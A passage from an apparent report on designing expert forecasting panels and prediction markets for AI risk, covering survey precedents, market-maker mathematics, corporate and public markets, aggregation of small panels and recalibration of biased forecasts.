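The bank changed several things at about the same time:

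- It invited many new forecasters.
- It fixed the dates for sending out and collecting the survey, and tightened the deadline. Croushore and Stark call the deadline the most important improvement.
- It made sure that everyone was forecasting the same variables.
- It added ten-year forecasts of inflation and, later, of growth and investment returns.

Invitations are the most direct explanation for the higher numbers. If fewer than 20 people were answering at the end of the 1980s and more than 30 were a few years later, at least a dozen or so must have been newcomers or returning members. The recovery isn't evidence that members stayed longer under the new management, and turnover remained high.

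The bank, as the new sponsor, also had a use for the answers. It took over the survey partly to continue its record of expected inflation, which matters for setting interest rates. In 2010 Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, told a Senate subcommittee that the Fed had added questions to learn how likely forecasters thought severe economic outcomes were. In January 2012 the Fed announced a goal of 2% inflation, and that spring the survey asked panelists how the goal affected their forecasts. Eight said they did not believe the Fed would achieve it. Forecasters could see that an institution with the power to act wanted their opinions, even unflattering ones. This may have encouraged them to stay, but the bank did not test whether it did.

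Speed is easier for this survey than for an AI panel because its participants forecast the economy as part of their jobs and are mostly handing over numbers they already have. They have about a week to answer, and staff publish the results roughly three days after the deadline. To fill in the quarter missed in 1990, the bank asked forecasters for printed copies of what they had predicted at the time. Few AI experts already have a forecast of AI-caused deaths, so for a panel, the answers lost to a one-week deadline might outweigh the benefit of fresher results.

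### When the summary leaves out the reasons

Experts may also care whether organisers report their forecasts accurately. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's Wave 5, which included a question about ForecastBench, the Institute's test of AI forecasting against a 2024 superforecaster baseline. In a blog post, the Institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on automated forecasting. The superforecasters' median date for AI systems to beat the baseline was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

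Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many forecasters who expected an early win for AI had also argued that the win would mean little. In their rationales, they noted that many of the questions concerned weather, sport or financial data, on which AI has an advantage, and that the organisers test several AI systems every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by luck. Some forecasts of an early win therefore reflected doubts about the test. The Institute had included these points in its full report but not in the blog post.

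The omission was smaller than Good Judgment implied, since the post did mention that people debated the result's significance. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that its forecasters remain better than machines. But its complaint points to a real problem for panels, because a date for reaching a milestone doesn't show how much the milestone matters. By the Institute's account, one model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026, years before any group's median date. By then the dates were useless, and readers needed the reasons to interpret the result.

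The post and the earlier error over the LEAP scenario question give panelists a reason to check how the Institute describes them, though nobody has measured whether the post led any superforecaster to leave.

Organisers can reduce the risk by asking two or three panelists from each group to read the draft summary before publication. The Delphi study did something similar on a larger scale by having its expert co-authors help review and edit the paper. Organisers can also print the main reservation next to the headline figure, for example "2028, though many doubt that the benchmark measures real forecasting skill".

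Some errors will still get through. In 2026 the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* page carried a notice that some tables had shown historical data from the previous quarter. The bank explained that it had replaced the data and that the mistake had not affected the forecasters' projections, the results or the data files, so panelists could see at once that their own answers were intact. The bank also publishes individual answers under code numbers, which lets outsiders find mistakes. It thanks seven researchers by name in its *Acknowledgments* for identifying problems in the data.

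### A routine for reporting back

A panel could report back to its experts after each wave without promising more influence than it has. The steps below draw on what the Czech, US and British programmes did, but no programme followed all of them.

1. **Name the decision and its reader before asking.** Take a cybersecurity agency that can spend $2 million on an emergency team, which would save $20 million if a major AI-enabled attack happened next year. The team is worth paying for if the chance of an attack is above 10%. Before the wave opens, an official writes down that the agency will fund the team if the panel's median is higher than that. If no reader exists, the organisers tell panelists that the question is for the public record.
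2. **Publish the numbers quickly and the arguments later.** Staff can calculate medians in a day or two. The rationales take longer, since 300 experts writing 92 words each produce about 27,000 words per question. INFER began using language models for such summaries in 2023, which saves time but gives organisers another reason to have panelists check the draft.
3. **Send each expert their own answer beside the group's.** A single page could show that the expert said 15%, the median was 6% and half the panel was between 2% and 12%, along with the best argument for a lower number. It should also tell the expert if the report quotes their rationale.
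4. **Ask the reader what happened, and publish the answer.** Three months later, the official chooses between "changed the decision", "considered, but did not change it" and "not used", and gives a reason.

If an agency writes down its threshold in advance, experts can see whether their forecast mattered even when the agency takes no visible action. If the median is 6% and the agency doesn't fund the team, the forecast still informed the decision, because a median of 14% would have led to a different one. Without the written commitment, nobody could tell this agency from one that never opened the report.

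Experts may find it discouraging to read that a forecast was not used, but the reason may be useful. If the forecast arrived after the budget meeting, organisers can reschedule the wave. If the official wanted a forecast for one sector and got one for the whole economy, organisers can change the question. Experts who know how governments work will also soon stop believing organisers who report only successes.

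The routine takes staff time, mostly for working with readers. The Czech organisers held several meetings with each partner to choose questions and another after delivering the report. They sometimes also drafted emails for partners to forward to colleagues. They recommend reports of three to ten pages that include the forecasters' reasons. LEAP could realistically follow this routine for only one or two questions per wave.

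An honest message telling an expert how their forecast was used will usually be about their argument. In a panel of 300, removing one person's forecast barely changes the median, so an organiser can't truthfully tell an expert that their 15% estimate influenced an agency. But if an official's briefing included a point that only that expert had made, the organiser can say so.

A panel could test the personal results page, an offer of authorship and the reports from readers about their decisions in one experiment. It would randomly assign each of its 339 experts to receive or not receive each of the three, independently of the other two. Each comparison would use all 339 experts, with about 170 in each group. The results would be nearly as precise as those from testing one thing at a time, unless the effects depended strongly on each other. Organisers would have to keep the reports from readers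 off the public website until the test ended.

### Anonymity, strategic answers and overstated influence

Crediting experts for their forecasts conflicts with keeping the forecasts anonymous. The Philadelphia Fed lists recent participants but doesn't link names to forecasts in the public data, so economists can contradict their firm's official position or give an extreme forecast without embarrassment. Croushore acknowledged that this also means forecasters can't claim credit for good forecasts or be held accountable for bad ones. But according to research cited by Croushore and Stark, some forecasters give extreme numbers to attract publicity when readers can see who made each forecast.

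AI panels have the added problem that some expert groups are small. If half of LEAP's roughly 27 top-lab experts skipped a question, a reader who wanted the lab staff's view would get only 13 or 14 people's answers. Colleagues could also identify the writer of a rationale from an unusual technical detail. Organisers can refuse to report results for groups below a minimum size and ask permission before passing on anyone's words.

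Telling experts that a decision depends on their answers also gives those who want a particular policy a reason to exaggerate. If 30 of 100 experts believe that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and the other 70 believe it is 2%, the mean is 4.4% and the median is 2%. If the 30 report 40% to encourage stricter rules, the mean rises to 13.4% but the median stays at 2%, because those experts were already above it. If 21 of the other 70 also report 40%, because they think even a 2% chance justifies strict rules, the median rises to 40%.

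The median therefore protects a panel against exaggeration by people with extreme views, but not by people near the middle. Paying for accuracy could deter people near the middle from exaggerating on questions that settle soon, but not on questions about 2100. On a question that settles soon, an expert who believes the probability is 2% and reports 40% would lose about $14 of every $100 at stake.

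Organisers can show experts that their forecasts will be used by telling them which decision is at stake. They can keep the probability that would change the decision between themselves and the decision-maker until the wave closes. Experts can still exaggerate without knowing that number, so organisers should also check whether answers change when experts know about the decision. One way is to tell a random half of the panel about the decision before they answer and the other half afterwards. If the informed half gives much higher or lower probabilities, the organisers should not publish the pooled median as the panel's honest belief. A difference could also mean that the informed half thought harder, and longer rationales would be a sign of that.

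Organisers are tempted to overstate the influence of forecasts because they have to satisfy funders as well as panelists. The claim that forecasts "inform policy" can mean that they changed a budget or that they were sent to someone who never read them. The Czech organisers set a better example by distinguishing the few partners who acted on the forecasts from those who only said they had used them. They also warned that large effects are hard to trace to a single forecast and that measurable effects tend to be small. A panel forecasting rare AI catastrophes should expect both problems even more, since a government that tightens its rules will usually have many reasons for doing so.

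## Prediction markets when few people trade

A prediction market produces a probability without a fixed panel. The organisers offer a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and anyone they admit can buy or sell it. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, use the example of a contract on a North Korean nuclear test. A price of $0.60 implies roughly a 60% chance that the test will take place by the stated date. Someone who believes the chance is 75% can buy at that price and expect to make $0.15 per contract, while someone who believes it is 40% can sell and expect to make $0.20. Their trades push the price towards their beliefs, and people who think the price is right don't trade.

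A prediction market avoids some of the problems of a panel. Experts don't have to answer a survey every month, and one who joins in the third year can trade on the same terms as everyone else. But the price doesn't show how many people agree with it. If the price of a contract on an AI catastrophe stays at 2% for a month, the experts may all think 2% is right, or none of them may have looked. Researchers also can't compare each expert's old and new forecasts, because most experts never state a forecast.

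The simplest markets also need enough people for trading to be possible. In a double auction, traders post offers to buy and sell, and a trade happens when two offers match. With ten participants, an expert who wants to buy may find that nobody is selling.

### The automated market maker

The economist Robin Hanson solved this problem with a program that is always willing to trade, known as a logarithmic market scoring rule. For each possible outcome i, the program keeps count of q_i, the number of contracts it has sold on that outcome. It then calculates

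C = b ln Σ exp(q_i / b)

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of outcome i is exp(q_i / b) divided by the sum of the same term over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to 1. The organisers choose b, which sets how much money it takes to move a price.

Suppose that b is 100, the price of an event is 2%, and an expert believes its probability is 4%. The expert does best by buying until the price reaches 4%:

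- **Purchase:** about 71.4 contracts, for 100 × ln(0.98 / 0.96) = 2.06 units
- **If the event happens:** a payout of 71.4 units, or a profit of 69.3
- **If it doesn't:** a loss of 2.06 units
- **Expected profit:** 0.04 × 69.3 − 0.96 × 2.06 = 0.79 units

The profit of 69.3 is 100 × ln(0.04 / 0.02). In general, a trader who moves the price of the actual outcome from p to q earns b × ln(q / p), which is a loss if q is lower than p. In effect, the program scores each trader's forecast with a proper scoring rule and pays the difference from the previous trader's score. When these payments are added up, the intermediate prices cancel, so the organisers' total loss, which is the subsidy that attracts traders, depends only on the starting and final prices. If n outcomes all start at the same price, the loss can't exceed b ln n, which is 69.3 units for a yes-or-no question with b = 100.

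For a rare event, most of that subsidy goes to whoever trades first. If the market opens at 50%, a trader who believes the probability is 2% expects to make 59.5 units by moving the price there, a trade that requires no expertise. An expert who then corrects the price from 2% to 4% expects to make only 0.79 units. Organisers can avoid this by opening the market at 2%, but then they could lose up to 391 units (100 × ln 50) if the event happens.

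LEAP's fee comes to about $28 per question. To offer a busy expert the same expected profit for correcting the price from 2% to 4%, the organisers would have to set b at about $3,500. The expert would stake $72 and, if 4% were right, would lose it 96 times out of 100. The organisers would need about $13,700 in reserve in case the event happened, although their expected loss would be only $28. Other experts who also put the probability at 4% would earn nothing, because the price would already be at 4%.

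### Catastrophes and distant dates

On a question about 2050, the expert's money would be unavailable for 24 years. At 4% interest, the 2.06 units would grow to 5.28 in that time, while the expected payout from the contracts is 2.86. If the question took more than about eight years to settle, an expert who held the contracts to the end could expect to do worse by making the correction than by earning interest.

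The price can be badly wrong without giving anyone a reason to trade, because traders' money is tied up until the question resolves. At 4% interest, $1 in 24 years is worth $0.39 today, so an expert who believes the probability is 4% should buy only below 1.6%, bet against the event only above about 63%, and not trade at prices in between. A platform can fix this by paying interest on the money it holds. Traders can also sell early, but only at the market price at the time, so they must expect someone else to have corrected it by then.

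A payout may also be worth little after a catastrophe. Suppose an expert believes that a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity has a 4% probability and would halve what a dollar can buy. A contract that pays out if the disaster happens is then worth buying only up to a price of about 2%. A contract that pays out on human extinction is worth nothing, because nobody would be alive to collect. Traders can profit only by betting against extinction, since that bet pays in every future in which they survive, and this pushes the price down even if they think extinction is likely.

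Markets are better suited to questions that settle within a year or two, such as whether an early warning sign has appeared. Like short-run survey questions, though, these may reveal little about a catastrophe decades away.

### Markets inside companies

Small markets can produce good forecasts under the right conditions. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets that Google, Ford and a basic materials company ran for their employees. In the last row of the table, a figure below 1 means that the market was more accurate than the company's own experts.

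| | Google | Ford | Third company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades per trader | 48 | 10 | 220 |
| Trades per market | 262 | 62 | 9 |
| Market's squared error relative to experts' | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.91 to 0.92 |

The comparisons cover demand for products at Google, weekly car sales at Ford and economic figures at the third company. Ford's experts are the hardest to beat because they produced formal forecasts that the company used to plan production. But the Ford comparison covers only 78 forecasts, and the gap between the market and the experts could be due to chance (p = 0.10). At the other two companies, the "expert forecast" was a range or threshold that a knowledgeable employee chose when setting up the market, perhaps with less care.

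The third company's markets averaged only nine trades each, yet from the beginning their prices closely matched how often the events happened. Of the 58 employees invited for their relevant knowledge, 57 took part. The markets used Hanson's market maker, so one person could trade at any time without waiting for another. Most questions concerned the economy, commodity prices or politics, which the traders could not influence. Hardly anyone left in almost five years, although the company offered no prizes, only publicity for the most successful traders. Cowgill and Zitzewitz take the high participation as a sign that managers emphasised the markets.

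A panel of 339 AI experts would have about six times as many people as this market, which had 57 traders. But those traders worked for one employer, and most of their questions settled within a month. A panel's organisers can't make forecasting part of the job for professors at other institutions, and many of the questions the organisers care about take decades to settle.

The same software gave poor results at Ford when employees traded on which new car features would appeal to focus groups. Prices opened at 50%, and those for features that divided employees stayed well above zero even after many trades. None of those features reached the required level of interest in the focus groups. The study covers only the first 15 days of these markets, and traders may have needed more time to learn.

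Ford then changed the rules so that contracts paid out based on the final market price instead of the focus groups' verdict. The same change would let a market on extinction pay traders while they are still alive, but, like reciprocal scoring, it would reward them for guessing the consensus.

Google's prediction markets were too optimistic, especially about whether the company would finish projects on time. Team members and their friends, who made about 10% of trades, were more likely to bet on success. They may have been overconfident, or they may have been trying to influence how managers saw their work. Other well-informed employees traded against them. An AI lab's staff might similarly underestimate the risks of their own products, and a market would correct this only if enough informed outsiders traded.

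Traders at Google and Ford who had done badly were less likely to return. Cowgill and Zitzewitz think this is one reason the early biases faded, along with practice. Losing poor performers matters less to a market than to a panel, because a market's organisers usually want only an accurate price. Google's traders were not typical of its workforce to begin with. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz report in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* that engineers and quantitative staff were more likely to take part and more successful.

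### Why the company markets faded

Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* gives an insider's account of two markets. The first, Prophit, launched in 2005, and about 20% of employees placed bets in it over the next three years. Its creators planned to open it to the public, but US gambling law was an obstacle. They asked a federal regulator to allow it, but support for looser financial rules collapsed after the 2008 crisis. The team couldn't get more engineers, most of its members left, and the last markets paid out in 2011. Bo Cowgill, one of the founders, later regretted treating the internal market as only a step towards a public product.

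Dan Schwarz launched the second market, Gleangen, in April 2020, when employees wanted to know when offices would reopen. By late 2022 about 15,000 people, or 8% of staff, had placed a bet, and more than 1,000 traded each month. Keeping people involved took constant effort. In 18 months Schwarz wrote, forecast and settled over a thousand markets, arranged prizes, held social events and once spent a weekend hanging flyers in office bathrooms. Employees could create their own questions, but most people are bad at writing them, according to an edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

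Managers had less use for the forecasts than Schwarz expected. Those who planned Google's data centres mostly accepted that a market would improve their accuracy, but cared more that their process was transparent and easy to adjust. At Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, a vice president praised Schwarz's trial market for spreading safety figures across the company, then said the division was trying to restrict that information. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or limited markets after prices pointed to trouble with a project.

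Gleangen also asked the wrong questions about AI. In 2022 it ran a prize contest for forecasts about large language models, asking when Google would add them to its products and how large its next model would be. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Schwarz concluded that executives had needed forecasts about Microsoft and OpenAI instead.

### Markets funded by US intelligence agencies

The US intelligence community ran a prediction market on its classified network from 2010 to 2020. Participants traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. Around 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, an average of about 44 each. One official told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates had cited the market's prices.

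No office wanted to run the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council took it on, then handed it back to the research agency that had helped launch it. That agency's leaders decided running an established system was not part of its mission, and funding ended in 2020. In 25 interviews with officials and analysts, 60% gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics as an obstacle to such tools, and 56% pointed to a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. Only 8% pointed to difficulty using the tools.

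The market may have been more accurate than the agencies' written reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found that its probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the outcome. For an event that happened, this is the difference between forecasting 60% and 71%. But the reports rarely contained numbers, so other analysts had to estimate the probabilities they implied. A published reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, adds that analysts who write reports are under far more pressure to account for their judgements, which may make them too cautious. The gap may therefore reflect working conditions as well as the advantages of a market.

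#### SciCast

SciCast is the closest precedent for a market on AI. George Mason University launched it in January 2014 with a grant from the same research agency, and Hanson helped to design it. Members of the public used it to forecast science and technology. They used points to change the group's probability and could link questions, so that a change in one forecast altered others. A market on AI could link, say, progress on a benchmark with the risk of a cyberattack. According to George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts science and technology events and innovations* (2014), the method had done 40% better than a simple average in a two-year test on geopolitical questions.

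Few people used it. In May 2014 SciCast had 473 questions and averaged fewer than 60 forecasts and comments a day, or about one per question every eight days. Hanson had said at the launch that the project couldn't pay participants, and noted in *SciCast Pays Out Big!* that many people involved doubted that payment would work. The organisers then tested it three times:

- **Payment for activity:** for four weeks, 60 randomly chosen forecasts or comments earned a badge on Wednesdays, a $25 gift card on Fridays and both on Tuesdays.
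- **Payment for short-run accuracy:** participants earned rewards based on how their forecasts looked a few weeks later.
- **Payment for longer-run accuracy:** from November 2014 to March 2015, the top 15 forecasters would each win $2,250 and the next 135 would each win $225.

Hanson announced these tests before they were complete, in posts that describe the designs but give no results. The results of the activity test would have been hard to interpret, because if people saved their forecasts for the days with gift cards, those days would look busy even if the total number of forecasts had not changed. The longer test was better designed, because only about half the questions counted towards the prizes at any time. According to Hanson's *SciCast pays huge*, the organisers hoped to compare accuracy on those questions with accuracy on the rest.

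SciCast lost its main funding in 2015 and closed. Its managers hoped to reopen it that autumn with a new sponsor, but had not done so by January 2016. Like the intelligence community's market, SciCast depended on a research budget and had no permanent owner.

### Comparing markets with polls

In a prediction poll, people enter their probabilities and organisers combine them. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared polls with markets in the largest experiment of this kind, published in 2017. More than 2,400 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project forecast 261 geopolitical events over two years, and were randomly assigned to trade in a double auction or to answer polls, alone or in teams.

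Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of poll answers. Team polls became more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the combined probability away from 50% because averaging makes forecasts too cautious. The polls' advantage was greatest in the early stages of long-running questions, which is encouraging for forecasts of AI risk. But the weights depended on a record of settled questions, which most new panels don't have.

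Who takes part seems to matter more than whether they use a market or a poll. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), also from Atanasov's group, reports that small groups of elite forecasters did much better than ordinary groups three times as large, in both markets and polls. The difference between markets and polls was much smaller. In a separate randomised experiment, the researchers found Hanson's market maker more accurate than a double auction, especially on questions with little trading. The market maker is therefore the better choice for a market of a few hundred experts.

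Researchers forecasting in their own field did about equally well with prediction markets and surveys. *Predicting replicability* (2021) combines four projects in which researchers answered a survey on whether published findings would hold up in new experiments, then traded on the same findings for 10 to 14 days. Across 103 findings, the correlation with the actual results was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for the average survey answer. In another such project, at least 50 people signed up to trade but only 39 did, and neither the market nor the survey predicted the results well.

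Polls have a clearer advantage in very small groups. Paul Healy and colleagues tested groups of three in laboratory experiments published in 2010. A repeated poll similar to a Delphi study beat a double auction market when the information was complex. A poll collects a number from everyone, including those who agree with the current estimate, while a market price reflects only the views of people who trade.

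*Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* proposes that participants first trade in a market, so that organisers can measure each person's skill and attitude to risk. After that, participants only report their beliefs, and organisers weight the reports by those measurements. This avoids constant trading, but skill measured on questions that resolve quickly would have to carry over to AI risk.

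### AI questions on public platforms in 2026

Four public sites are the main sources of crowd forecasts about AI. People trade with real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, and with play money on Manifold. The fourth, Metaculus, is a polling site where people enter probabilities and receive scores.

Hardly any of the money in real-money prediction markets concerns AI risk. According to Schwarz's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (Asterisk, 2026), traders exchange billions of dollars a month on Polymarket and Kalshi, but about 90% of Kalshi's volume comes from sport, and over 80% of Polymarket's comes from sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections. The two sites have had a few dozen markets on AI, worth about $25 million in total, mostly on which company will have the best model on a certain date. By comparison, traders have put $3.8 billion into 2,821 markets on risks such as wars and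 bank failures.

Even the existing AI markets are of little use for assessing danger. Kalshi's weekly market on the best AI model settles by a public vote on a site called Arena, which experts do not consider a credible measure. On both prediction market sites, most trading in the useful categories is on questions that settle in under 90 days, while a LEAP question about 2050 covers a period about 100 times as long.

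A large trading volume doesn't guarantee accuracy, or even many traders, since a few people may each have staked thousands of dollars. Schwarz found that markets with more trading were more accurate among those lasting at least 90 days, about a quarter of the total, but found no significant relationship among shorter ones. Low volume can be a warning sign. Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19 averaged $8,000 in volume. In one, the price implied a 3% chance of a rise in German cases, which happened when the Omicron variant arrived a week later. One such miss could be chance, but Schwarz counted several big misses in these markets.

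People can forecast more distant dangers on Manifold and Metaculus. Any Manifold user can open a market on almost any subject, including an AI catastrophe, without persuading the company that it will attract bettors. The site had more than 8,000 monthly traders in August 2024, but they were spread over all its questions. Manifold's play money reduces the problem of locking up savings for decades, although a trader who commits points to a question about 2100 can't use them elsewhere.

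Metaculus has asked about global catastrophes since at least 2018 and doesn't require forecasters to tie up money. Its forecasts on risks, health and technology have been well calibrated for over ten years, according to Asterisk, but institutions have made little use of them. Participation on AI questions has been uneven. Sempere and Lawsen report that the site's $50,000 tournament on AI progress attracted very few forecasters in its first round. One of the two, a leading forecaster on the site, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community median on every question. An AI risk question may therefore have many more forecasters than people who have thought about it.

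### Insiders and manipulators

Staff at AI labs often know the answers to questions people bet on, such as when a company will release its next model. Trading on this knowledge may break their employer's rules or the law, and in 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for trading on prediction markets. Insider trading makes prices more accurate, but outsiders lose money to insiders and may stop trading. This leaves fewer people to correct the price on questions where nobody has inside knowledge.

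A market maker's subsidy would reward such leaks. Suppose an employee knows that a model will come out this week and the price is 30%. With b = 100, moving the price to 99% earns 100 × ln(0.99 / 0.30), or about 119 units, from the organisers. An employee who knew about an unreported accident could also profit from the harm by betting that the company would have to disclose one, and would then have a reason to keep quiet until placing the bet.

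Organisers who ban lab staff from trading lose some of the best-informed forecasters, as LEAP does when experts skip questions because they have inside information. Labs can instead run markets among their own employees. In 2024 an Anthropic employee announced that the company had started one aimed at decision-makers. Outsiders can't see the prices in such a market, so it can't replace a public panel. Google also left its most commercially sensitive goals out of its internal market, Prophit, because good forecasts of them would have been inside information.

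A thin market is also easy to manipulate. In 2017 an unknown polling firm published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. Michael McDonald, a political scientist who looked into the poll, suspected that its makers wanted attention and perhaps to move the price.

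In the market described earlier, with b at about $3,500, a campaigner could spend about $300 to raise the price of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 10% and quote the new figure to journalists. On a question that settles soon, anyone who still believed 2% would expect to make about $180 by reversing the trade, so the false price would last only until such a person noticed it. On a question about 2050, the cost of locking up the money would outweigh that profit, and the price could stay at 10% for years.

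## Calibrating and combining the forecasts of a small panel

In a prediction market, trading combines people's beliefs into one price. A panel's organisers have to combine the forecasts themselves. They choose how many experts to ask, how much weight to give each one, and whether to adjust the combined forecast for the group's past errors.

### How many experts are enough

Averaging cancels the mistakes that experts make separately, but not the ones they share. If each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, the average of n experts has an error variance of

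σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding experts shrinks only the second term. If ρ is 0.3, the variance is 0.37σ² with ten experts and 0.307σ² with a hundred, which is only 17% less. Even an unlimited number of experts would be no more accurate than 3.3 independent ones. The 0.3 is an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of AI risk.

A panel meant only to forecast accurately can therefore be small, but one meant to show what a field believes needs to be larger. If most AI researchers overestimate a risk for the same reason, a survey of their opinions should reproduce the overestimate. The shared error is then part of what the organisers want to measure, and only the term (1 − ρ)/n matters, which shrinks as the panel grows.

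| Experts | Error variance as a forecast of the event | Error variance as a measure of the field's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 0.70σ² |
| 3 | 0.53σ² | 0.23σ² |
| 10 | 0.37σ² | 0.07σ² |
| 100 | 0.307σ² | 0.007σ² |
| 339 | 0.302σ² | 0.002σ² |

Going from ten experts to a hundred barely improves the forecast, but it cuts the sampling variance in the estimate of the field's opinion by 90%. If three out of ten experts put the risk of catastrophe above 10%, the share of the whole field that agrees could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. If 30 out of 100 do, the range is 21% to 40%. Both ranges assume that the organisers drew the experts at random and that everyone answered. A large panel of volunteers can still misrepresent its field, and reweighting for who answered only partly corrects this.

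Small groups of skilled forecasters do well in practice. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, compares human groups on ForecastBench, where an average of eight superforecasters answered each question. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.111, compared with 0.145 for the median forecast in a survey of the general public.

Adding weaker forecasters can make a group's combined forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest between AI forecasting programs and a team of ten human professionals. The ten best programs combined finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that could easily be chance, while all 274 combined finished 12.08 points behind. Experts probably differ less in skill than these programs do, so a panel would lose less by admitting everyone.

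### How accurate AI forecasts have been

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the 172 XPT questions that had settled by then. Four concerned AI performance, including when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
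|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four probably reflect one surprise, the speed at which language models improved, and in that case the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

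Experts did not have this advantage on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

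Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute thinks this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

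The most accurate quarter of participants on these questions held much the same views about the long-run risk of catastrophe as the least accurate quarter. Half of the XPT experts dropped out along the way, so the people compared were also an unusual group.

The Institute has not published scores for LEAP, but one of the panelists, Benjamin Todd, has compared some of its forecasts with results. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) covers 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months.

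Several of the LEAP questions were among the clearest misses:

- **FrontierMath:** Todd predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- **LiveCodeBench Pro:** Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was again well above average. The result was 53% a year before that date.
- **AI-assisted work:** most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

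AI researchers' forecasts for mathematics appear to have been decades too late. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

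The timing of Todd's exercise makes forecasters look somewhat more prone to underestimating AI progress than they were. Benchmark records only go up, so by October 2026 a forecast for December could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

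The 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI reviewed were too high on SWE-Bench Verified but too low on cybersecurity, so a single correction for all AI forecasts would help on some questions and hurt on others. Forecasters had good reasons to expect higher SWE-Bench Verified scores, such as the effort that labs put into that benchmark, and Epoch's reviewer found it puzzling that scores had stopped near 80%.

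### Recalibrating against past questions

If a group's forecasts are consistently too high or too low, organisers can measure the error on settled questions and correct the next forecasts by the same amount. Bright Line Watch, a group that regularly surveys political scientists about American democracy, does this because its experts expect too many bad events.

In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Andrew Little checked predictions of 69 harmful events, such as deadly violence over an election result. An average of 254 experts forecast each event. They gave the events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% happened. In the October 2024 survey, the average probability was 44%, and 11% of the events happened. When an individual expert gave an event a probability above 90%, it happened only 61% of the time.

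Little fitted a curve that converts a median forecast into the rate at which events with that forecast had occurred. The curve turns a median of 70% into 41% and one of 50% into 14%. Forecasts close to 100% hardly change.

Organisers can do something similar by hand with a formula that Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, describe as widely used. It works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, negative below it and positive above it:

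new log-odds = γ × old log-odds + τ

Here γ stretches or compresses the forecasts and τ moves them all up or down. Little's two conversions are enough to find both numbers:

1. **Find τ.** A forecast of 50% has log-odds of 0, so τ is the log-odds of 14%, which is −1.815.
2. **Find γ.** The log-odds of 70% are 0.847 and those of 41% are −0.364. So γ = (−0.364 + 1.815) / 0.847 = 1.713.
3. **Convert a new forecast.** For a median of 60%, the log-odds are 0.405, and 1.713 × 0.405 − 1.815 = −1.121.
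4. **Turn the result back into a probability.** The odds are e^−1.121 = 0.326, and 0.326 / 1.326 is about 25%.

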